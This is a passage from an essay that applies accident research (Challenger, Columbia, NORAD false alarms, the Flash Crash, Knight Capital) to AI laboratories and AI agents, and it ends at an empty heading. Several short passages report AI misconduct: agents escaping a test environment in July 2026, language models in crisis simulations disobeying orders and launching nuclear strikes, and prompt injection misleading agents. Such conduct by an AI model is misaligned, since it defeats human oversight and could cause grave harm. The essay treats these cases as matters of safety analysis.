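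Others judged the managers more severely. In his essay *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly called the private discussion at Thiokol an "unethical decision-making forum". The Commission also found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to the next level of management, as NASA required. Vaughan's statement that most launches had no booster anomalies holds only for the joints between segments. When the nozzle joints are included, the Commission's records show heat or erosion on 14 of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, including eight of the nine in 1985. Her theory explains the early years very well but is less convincing about the last six months, when several engineers no longer treated the damage as normal and their managers knew it.

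### Drift, and the loss of Columbia

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account of such processes in 1997. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it runs out of money; if it crosses the second, it overloads its staff; and if it crosses the third, it has accidents. Managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both tend to push the organisation towards the accident boundary. Nobody can see exactly where that boundary is, and backups make it harder to see because a mistake that a backup catches has no visible consequence.

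Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, developed this idea in his book *Drift into Failure*, emphasising that the steps are small and that each makes the next easier to justify. Vaughan focuses mostly on how people interpret warnings, whereas Rasmussen and Dekker describe pressures that can move an organisation even if it gets no warnings. The understaffed utility in the imagined blackout could have drifted this way for years.

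NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visual evidence. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original designers did not anticipate this, but engineers came to treat it as a maintenance problem because the usual result was damaged tiles. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this incident a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

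The Board compared NASA's body of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger deviations. It found the same pattern as before Challenger, but this is not independent support for Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that she largely wrote the relevant chapter of the Board's report. The facts about the foam don't depend on her, though, and in one respect they fit the theory better than the facts about the O-rings do. The Board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam, so it seems hardly anyone still saw it as a danger.

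Columbia also shows how hard it is to reverse the process. After Challenger, NASA removed or transferred managers, improved its records of anomalies and created a new safety office. But Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that the safety staff at each NASA centre still got their funding from the activities they were checking. Later budget cuts undid some of the reforms that had worked.

### From NASA and Boeing to AI laboratories

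Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same kind of drift however capable their systems become. They take four mechanisms from the research on organisational failure:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like delay, until the people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
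- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from people with the authority to act on them.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

Their main example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and chose to modify the old 737 because this was quicker than designing a new aircraft and avoided expensive retraining for pilots. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave MCAS more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. In both crashes the sensor gave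 false readings and the pilots could not overcome the software. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers.

The case is good evidence about oversight but a weaker example of Vaughan's process. Boeing made the important changes before the aircraft entered service, so a long series of safe flights could not have made MCAS seem normal. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode them. That is fairly close to the knowing trade-off that Vaughan rejected as an explanation of NASA's conduct.

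Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI laboratories. The companies compete with one another, and governments add to the pressure by treating AI as a contest between the United States and China. Staff take good benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, although benchmarks can miss dangerous behaviour. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and several have resigned and complained publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety tests. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

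The comparison with aviation is most awkward on oversight. Regulators supervised Boeing for decades before their oversight weakened, but outside oversight of AI companies was never strong enough to weaken in the same way. An AI company may also have no settled standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues recognise this and think it makes the problem worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard.

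Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that resignations, revised safety policies and gaps between benchmarks and real use are what one would expect from companies that are normalizing danger, but also from companies learning under difficult conditions. AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness of the risks won't help if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

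To tell the two explanations apart, they propose studying every published revision of the companies' safety policies. Researchers would record whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser, and whether it followed new safety information or a competitor's move. If companies are learning, revisions should follow safety findings, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or more demanding. If companies are normalizing danger, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive over time, and provisions for matching competitors should become harder to remove.

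Some of the relevant evidence is public. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the kind of provision to look for when applying the test, but one clause cannot settle the question. The framework also requires OpenAI to acknowledge any such change publicly and to conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI ever uses the clause and, if so, what it knew about its own models at the time.

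Timing alone could mislead researchers. A laboratory may publish a new policy in the same month that it tests a stronger model and a rival releases one, so the policy could be a response to either event. Judged by timing, NASA would have seemed responsive to safety evidence, because it set its erosion limits after new damage, calculations and laboratory tests. It had plenty of safety information and used it to justify flying. Whether the rules became looser therefore seems more revealing than what prompted the change, although a company can have good reasons to relax a rule that proved too strict.

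Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the accounts of former employees, some of whom say that standards slipped while nothing visibly went wrong. The comparison would be most useful if it also included people who stayed, since those who resign in protest are likely to have the worst opinion of a company.

None of the accidents Barkett and colleagues discuss came close to being a catastrophe for society. They suggest that a large AI failure might leave no chance to recover or learn from it, but the normalization of deviance explains only why an organisation would miss the warnings. As with Perrow's theory, the scale of the harm needs a separate explanation.

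### Growing trust in unreliable outputs

Normalization may be easier to observe among the companies that use AI models than inside the laboratories. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued this in December 2025, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can mislead them by hiding instructions in a web page or document that they will read, which is called "prompt injection". Companies still let models take important actions based on such material. This usually goes well, so they relax their checks or stop asking a person to approve each step. Rehberger thinks they are confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

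The arithmetic is similar to NASA's. Suppose a programmer approves 500 actions by a coding agent, sees no problem and switches off the approval step. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or six failures a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. The record is even less informative about attacks, because attackers may not target a system until it controls something valuable.

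The programmer may still be right to switch approval off. Models have become more reliable, most mistakes in code can be undone, and 500 good results are some evidence that the agent is reliable. Rehberger's argument is strongest when one bad action could do lasting damage, for instance if the agent can delete a company's records or send money.

### The organisations that drifted safely

Vaughan's documents date from before the accident, but she chose the case knowing how it ended. A memo about O-rings stands out to a reader who knows that an O-ring failure destroyed the shuttle. At the time, the O-rings were one of many worries about an experimental vehicle. This is why the Board objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player knows that the next shot may be fatal.

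Perrow's complaint that investigators overlook the plants that ran safely also applies to research on drift. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, healthcare and rail. They take this as support for the theory, but it also makes the theory less useful for prediction. If 90% of organisations that have a disaster drifted beforehand, and 60% of similar organisations without one drifted too, finding drift at a company would multiply the odds of a disaster by only 1.5.

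NASA's handling of other problems provides a partial comparison. Under much the same schedule pressure, it stopped flights, sometimes for months, to fix a cracked fuel duct and other faults that clearly threatened the shuttle. People mostly gave way to the pressure when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle had so far survived it. Finding out how dangerous it was to accept such problems would require counting the anomalies that NASA accepted and that never hurt anyone, and there were probably a great many.

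But some of the O-ring evidence should have alarmed even someone who did not know that Challenger would be lost. The nozzle ring from the April 1985 flight had lost nearly twice as much rubber as Thiokol had calculated was possible. At the Commission's hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle, he should have doubted it for the other joints too. An auditor at an AI company could look for the same sequence, in which a model's behavior falls well outside a written prediction and the company releases the model before anyone has worked out why the prediction failed.

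## Nuclear false alarms and the limits of redundancy

The accidents that Perrow and Vaughan studied killed thousands of people at most. An accidental nuclear war could kill far more, because governments keep many nuclear weapons ready to fire. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) cites an estimate that a war in 1983 could have killed about 100 million people on the first day and a billion within months. A billion was more than a fifth of the people then alive, about twice Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe.

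Nuclear war is the case where accident theory comes closest to explaining an existential catastrophe without any AI agent. But such a war would not be an existential catastrophe unless the survivors could never recover, and nothing in the theory implies that. False alarms provide the best evidence on the separate question of whether a technical fault could start a nuclear war.

### A test program and a faulty chip

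The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, was responsible for detecting a missile attack. Satellites looked for the heat of missile engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this cross-check a critical part of the design. Time was short because a Soviet missile launched from land took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less.

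Officers assessed suspicious signals in three kinds of conference call. In 1979 duty officers held 78 Missile Display Conferences about possible threats to North America and 1,544 about other events. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, and Hart and Goldwater count four in 1979 and 1980. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

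The first of the four false alarms came in October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, got a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

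On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on the way from submarines alone. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the explanation a distortion. Attack simulation software being used to test NORAD's computers had got into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

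During the false alarm, the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had noticed the mismatch between the warning and the sensor data within a minute and judged the alarm false in under six. But according to a later National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown was reporting on a system he was responsible for.

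A 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. To check its lines to the other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Early on 3 June 1980, the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which saw nothing unusual, because its own screens got their data by another route and it had no display of what it was sending out. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. Twelve minutes later, false numbers reached the Pentagon, where the screens soon showed that 220 missiles had landed.

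Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed from post to post. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference call had already started the aircraft's launch procedure.

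NORAD added a software check to catch the error. When it tried to reproduce the fault on 6 June, the false numbers got past the check and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he considered the situation "very serious" and had less confidence in the computers than before.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call reporting 250 missiles and then received another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

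In June the false numbers were random, so the command posts' screens contradicted one another, which revealed the error. In the earlier alarm, the test software had sent every command post the same false attack data, so agreement between their screens was not evidence of a real attack. Satellites and radars exposed the error both times because they did not depend on the equipment that had failed.

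### Sunlight on the clouds over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked alarms from the new Soviet warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from Montana, and then four more. Petrov had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made little sense to him. Soviet ground radars showed no missiles, and he reported a false alarm.

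Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the false alarm. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep background light out of the sensors. But near the autumn equinox, the satellite, the missile field and the sun could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. This is the kind of unforeseen interaction that Perrow had in mind. The five apparent launches were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because they had a common cause. One satellite was picking up sunlight from one cloud after another. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle.

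Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous". Pavel Podvig later gave a calmer account on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). There were at least three levels of command above Petrov's, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. More importantly, Soviet forces planned to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. An alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. That command would have removed a safeguard, but it was still well short of a launch. Chatham House also treats it as the step Petrov may have prevented.

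The United States had less room for delay because missiles in silos are easy targets, and planners wanted the option to launch them before Soviet warheads arrived. The National Security Archive (2019) quotes a Carter administration critique according to which a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but should not have to. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argues that the option to launch early weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Missile flight times limit how long anyone can wait, but firing before impact is a policy that a government can change.

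### High-reliability theory and Sagan's test

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about what happened in June, because people had recognised that the data were false and prevented any irreversible action. High-reliability theory gives this optimism a broader basis, holding that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents, even though the people in them make mistakes.

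Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began research on high reliability organizations at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. The carriers were especially puzzling. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts report that flight operations went very well even though the crew was young and inexperienced and half the officers left every year. *High reliability organizations* lists the features these researchers credit, including leaders who put safety first, constant training, freedom for people close to a problem to act on it, and several independent channels for communication and decisions.

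In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high reliability theory against Perrow's normal accident theory. Nuclear forces seemed likely to be highly reliable, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Purcell's review of the book, also titled *The Limits of Safety*, lists Sagan's main cases as the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's false warnings and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan then used later events, such as a nuclear alert in 1973, to see whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes.

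Sagan sided mostly with Perrow. He treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents, and complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape when the design of the command system was at fault. But he did not think the commanders were incompetent. In a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that they had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone could reasonably have expected.

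Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Sagan's near misses fit either theory, since a reader can credit either luck or strong defences with preventing disaster. They also argue, against the Berkeley researchers, that aircraft carriers can delay or divert planes, particularly in peacetime, so their good record may show the value of slack and reveal little about tightly coupled systems.

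The theories are easier to compare on learning, because high-reliability theory expects organisations to study their near misses. NORAD did learn something from the false alarm of November 1979, since it launched no fighters the following June. It also redesigned the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. But before June 1980 it had kept no records of false messages caused by faulty equipment, and could only estimate that there were two or three a year. GAO, the auditor that reports to Congress, found that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system for NORAD in September 1979, two months before test software set off the November alarm. In 1985 GAO testified that the false events had not stopped. On this evidence, Sagan's argument about NORAD's computers is the stronger one, though the people reading the screens did about as well as high-reliability theory would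 predict.

### Why backups disappoint

If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001). But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fault in software they share, that cause alone disables the pair once in 10,000 uses (0.1 × 0.001). The other failures almost never coincide, so the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would if all the failures were independent.

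A third safeguard would reduce the risk to one in a billion if all three were independent. If the shared cause affects the third too, the risk stays at about one in 10,000. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, lowering the risk to about one in 90,000.

How often the safeguards are used also matters. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats, roughly 100 a year. At that rate, two independent safeguards would fail together about once in 10,000 years, while two that shared the cause of failure would do so about once a century. These figures don't estimate the risk of war, because the failure rates are invented and a launch would have required more than two mistakes. They show how much can depend on an unchecked assumption that safeguards fail independently.

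Backups can also change how people behave. Leveson and colleagues argue that Challenger's second O-ring made managers more willing to launch, even though the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Sagan later argued that adding guards at nuclear sites might not make them safer. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, adds other concerns, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. But Bunn points out that these arguments only call for careful thought about how many guards to use, and that extra guards might still help substantially. Redundancy can help warning systems too, as it did when satellite and radar data were cross-checked.

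Extra checks against false alarms make it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each of two sensors misses a real attack once in 1,000 times, a commander who waits for both to agree will miss one about twice in 1,000. Political leaders wanted forces that would always fire when ordered and never fire by mistake, and Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the "always/never dilemma". Defense Secretary Harold Brown worried about both sides of it, and told President Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real one.

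### Decades without an accidental war

The strongest evidence for the optimists is that no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear strike. By late 2026, 77 years had passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the probability of accidental war were the same every year, 77 years without such a war would put that probability below about 3.8% a year, at 95% confidence. At 1% a year, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding accidental war for that long. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is consistent with both a tiny risk and one that would probably lead to war within a century.

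The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than a record without shuttle losses would be, because nobody would survive to record a war that killed everyone. Any living historian would find no such war in the record, however high the risk had been. But a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so this selection effect is only partial, and the absence of nuclear war is still some evidence of safety.

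Near misses can be counted more reliably because people survive them, but the published cases are also a selection. Secrecy hides some of them. The public didn't learn of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 for about three decades, and Brown wanted to fix the computers "with a minimum of publicity". On the other hand, writers retell the few dramatic alarms and pass over thousands of conferences that ended quietly.

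The American alarms came at a fortunate time. Relations with Moscow were relatively calm in November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, so officers were sceptical from the start. Sagan argues that the outcome might have been worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. In the calculation above, a crisis is a shared cause, because it makes everyone in the chain of command more willing to believe an alarm. Petrov is a partial counterexample, since he doubted his screens at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War. A single false alarm in peacetime seems very unlikely to start a war. The risk is probably concentrated in crises, and in countries prepared to fire before the first warhead lands.

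### AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments began to automate nuclear command long before modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could start a semi-automatic retaliatory strike if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership was lost. A few officers in a bunker still had to trigger the strike.

The United States has since planned to connect its nuclear command to a much broader AI project. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI is supposed to organise and analyse incoming data with increasing speed and autonomy. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. As they describe it, the strategy uses AI to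 support decisions and does not hand launch decisions to software. In 2025 congressional auditors were still recommending a framework to guide investment and measure progress, so the plan is weak evidence of what is already in use.

Fujimoto and Benz also discuss experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and none was part of a real warning system. A model that disobeyed an order to hold fire would also fit an agent-centred account better than a sociotechnical one.

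AI could remove the independent checks that exposed earlier alarms as false. Suppose one model combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, and an officer asks a second assistant, built on the same model, to check it. The same error could mislead both. AI could also make false alarms rarer, for instance by recognising sunlight on clouds or comparing outgoing messages with the sensor data. Much depends on whether officers can still see the original readings by a separate route.

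In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 commitments are broader because they also cover the information that leaders receive.

None of these promises comes with inspections. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and note that AI has no equivalent test. An inspector might confirm that a human officer has to approve a launch, but would find it much harder to establish whether the officer has any independent way to tell when the software is wrong.

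## The 2010 Flash Crash and failures at machine speed

The officers who doubted false missile warnings had a few minutes to compare their screens with other evidence. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, programs trading American shares and futures caused a collapse in prices, the worst of which lasted less than five minutes. This "Flash Crash" is unusually well documented because exchanges record every trade. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, and they did not need to coordinate with one another the way OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

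### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts worth about $50,000 each that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, published a joint staff report that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives much of the same timeline. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes,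 whereas the company had once spread a sale of this size over more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the first futures contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought some and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but they were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

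This mattered because the selling program set its pace by trading volume. Suppose that other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in that minute. Total volume then settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*m*). If *m* is 1, the program adds about 10% to *B*. If *m* is 5, volume reaches 1.8 times *B*, and if *m* is 10, it reaches ten times *B*. If *m* is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. Real trading is much messier, but the formula shows how buyers who resell at once can make a seller speed up when it should slow down.

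By 2:45:28, E-mini prices had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. The exchange reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

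Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their programs to stop after a sudden price move so that staff could investigate. That was sensible for each firm, but when many of them stopped at once, sellers had almost nobody to sell to. Small investors' "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, kept arriving. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining quotes were placeholders nobody had expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3:08.

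Nearly every program had worked roughly as intended. The selling program kept to its 9% target, the fast traders avoided large holdings, the arbitrageurs kept futures and shares in line, and the firms' automatic stops limited their losses. A tester who examined these programs one at a time might have questioned the selling program's instruction to ignore price but would probably have passed the rest. The crash is perhaps the closest case so far to what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

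### Who caused the crash?

Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The fund company, Waddell & Reed, denied that its sale had been disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off and that the price had rallied during its trade, which is true of the later part of the sale, after the five-second pause. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, argued that its futures market had stayed orderly while share trading broke down. Both companies had an obvious interest in avoiding blame.

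Kirilenko and colleagues had better evidence on the fast traders, since they could see the trades of more than 15,000 accounts. They took the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and compared their behaviour on 6 May with the previous three days. The relationship between these accounts' holdings and price changes did not shift significantly while prices were falling. The fast traders had never been willing to hold much, and they did not panic or malfunction on 6 May. Together with slower intermediaries, they held at most 6,000 contracts, while longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought during the fall.

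This doesn't completely clear the fast traders. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices dropped further. Even on ordinary days they profited from being quick. They made about 58% of the purchases that used up the last offers before a price rise, compared with 34% of all purchases that took existing offers. A market that relies on them has intermediaries who trade heavily but have little capacity to absorb a large sale, and high volume can hide this.

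Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused the trader Navinder Singh Sarao of "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. His program had allegedly put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC found that he had contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

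Sarao's guilt explains less of the crash than it might seem to. He manipulated prices on at least 11 other days, over nearly four years, without a comparable crash. His orders were also small compared with the $4.1 billion sale, although the two are hard to compare because he meant to cancel his orders. He may have made a fragile market worse, but it is hard to see how his orders could have produced those prices without the large sale, the fast resale and the lack of buyers.

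### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The loss at Knight Capital, a large American broker, is much easier to trace to one firm. On 1 August 2012 Knight was due to join a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange and had updated the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

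The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg. In 2012 Knight reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg began trading with nothing to stop it once the orders were filled.

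In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same fault on those servers.

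Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 automatic emails about the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

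Three changes made years apart combined in a way nobody at Knight foresaw, as Perrow's theory would predict. But one competent colleague checking the servers would probably have prevented the loss, and a program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have limited it. No single firm could have done as much to prevent or limit the Flash Crash. Waddell & Reed could have sold more slowly, but it could not have made the fast traders hold more contracts or kept other firms' programs running.

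### When powerful people know the danger

In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), Perrow rejected his own theory as an explanation of the 2008 financial crisis, although the crisis looks like an even better example of it. Banks had sold one another securities so complicated that few people understood them, and the failure of one firm quickly threatened others. Perrow accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but argued that senior people in banks and government had made it so for their own benefit, and had known that they were exposing their firms, their customers and society to great risks.

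Explanations that blame no one have an important limit. If they treat complexity as a fact of nature, the people who profit from it can call any disaster unforeseeable. Perrow's theory of normal accidents applies to people who try hard to be safe and fail anyway, not to a bank that lobbies against rules meant to contain its risks.

How much the bankers knew is disputed. Senior executives at Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns lost fortunes in their own companies' shares, which suggests they did not expect a collapse, although they had also cashed out large sums in earlier years. They may have known that the system was dangerous without believing that the danger was close. In that case, they would fall somewhere between deliberate gamblers and NASA's managers, who Vaughan concluded were not gambling deliberately.

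The 2008 crisis also did far more harm than either of the fast failures. Millions of people lost jobs or homes, while most share prices recovered from the Flash Crash within the hour. Speed makes a failure hard to interrupt, but the damage depends more on whether people can reverse its effects.

### Errors among AI agents

Companies now use AI agents for work that involves other firms' agents, such as handling orders and customer queries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such deployments by who governs them. In the simplest kind, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority.

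Knight's failure resembles the first arrangement, since the firm owned everything that needed fixing. The Flash Crash resembles the second, since many firms' programs traded on exchanges that could pause trading and cancel trades, but no firm could control the other firms' programs. Reid and colleagues argue that possible controls move further out of a company's reach at each stage. On the open internet, an agent that receives bad information may have no exchange to report it to.

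Most work on how such failures might spread still consists of classifying them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, for instance, develops scenarios in which agents trading electricity all follow the same signal and destabilise the market, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. Engineers can test for these failures, but the scenarios are not evidence of how often the failures happen. Reid and colleagues likewise offer a selection of possible failures, weighted by current evidence, and acknowledge gaps in that evidence.

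The measured results are narrower. The group biases described in *The CASE Framework*, for example, arose in coordination games, which are very different from several hundred companies whose agents pay one another's invoices. The 2010 trading records are still better evidence of what a cascade looks like in a working market.

Similar models could make cascades worse. Suppose ten agents handle an invoice in turn, and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error. If every agent also catches half of the errors it receives, about 2% of invoices come out wrong. If the agents share a blind spot and catch none of one another's errors, 9.6% come out wrong. Adding more agents of the same kind would then raise the error rate, even if their job was to check the invoices.

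Unlike the program that sold the E-minis, an agent built on a capable language model could probably consider whether a 5% fall in four minutes was a reason to wait, and it might ask someone. This should prevent some failures like the one in 2010. But the same caution could reproduce another part of the crash if thousands of agents built on the same model became cautious at the same moment and stopped buying.

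### Why the crash stopped

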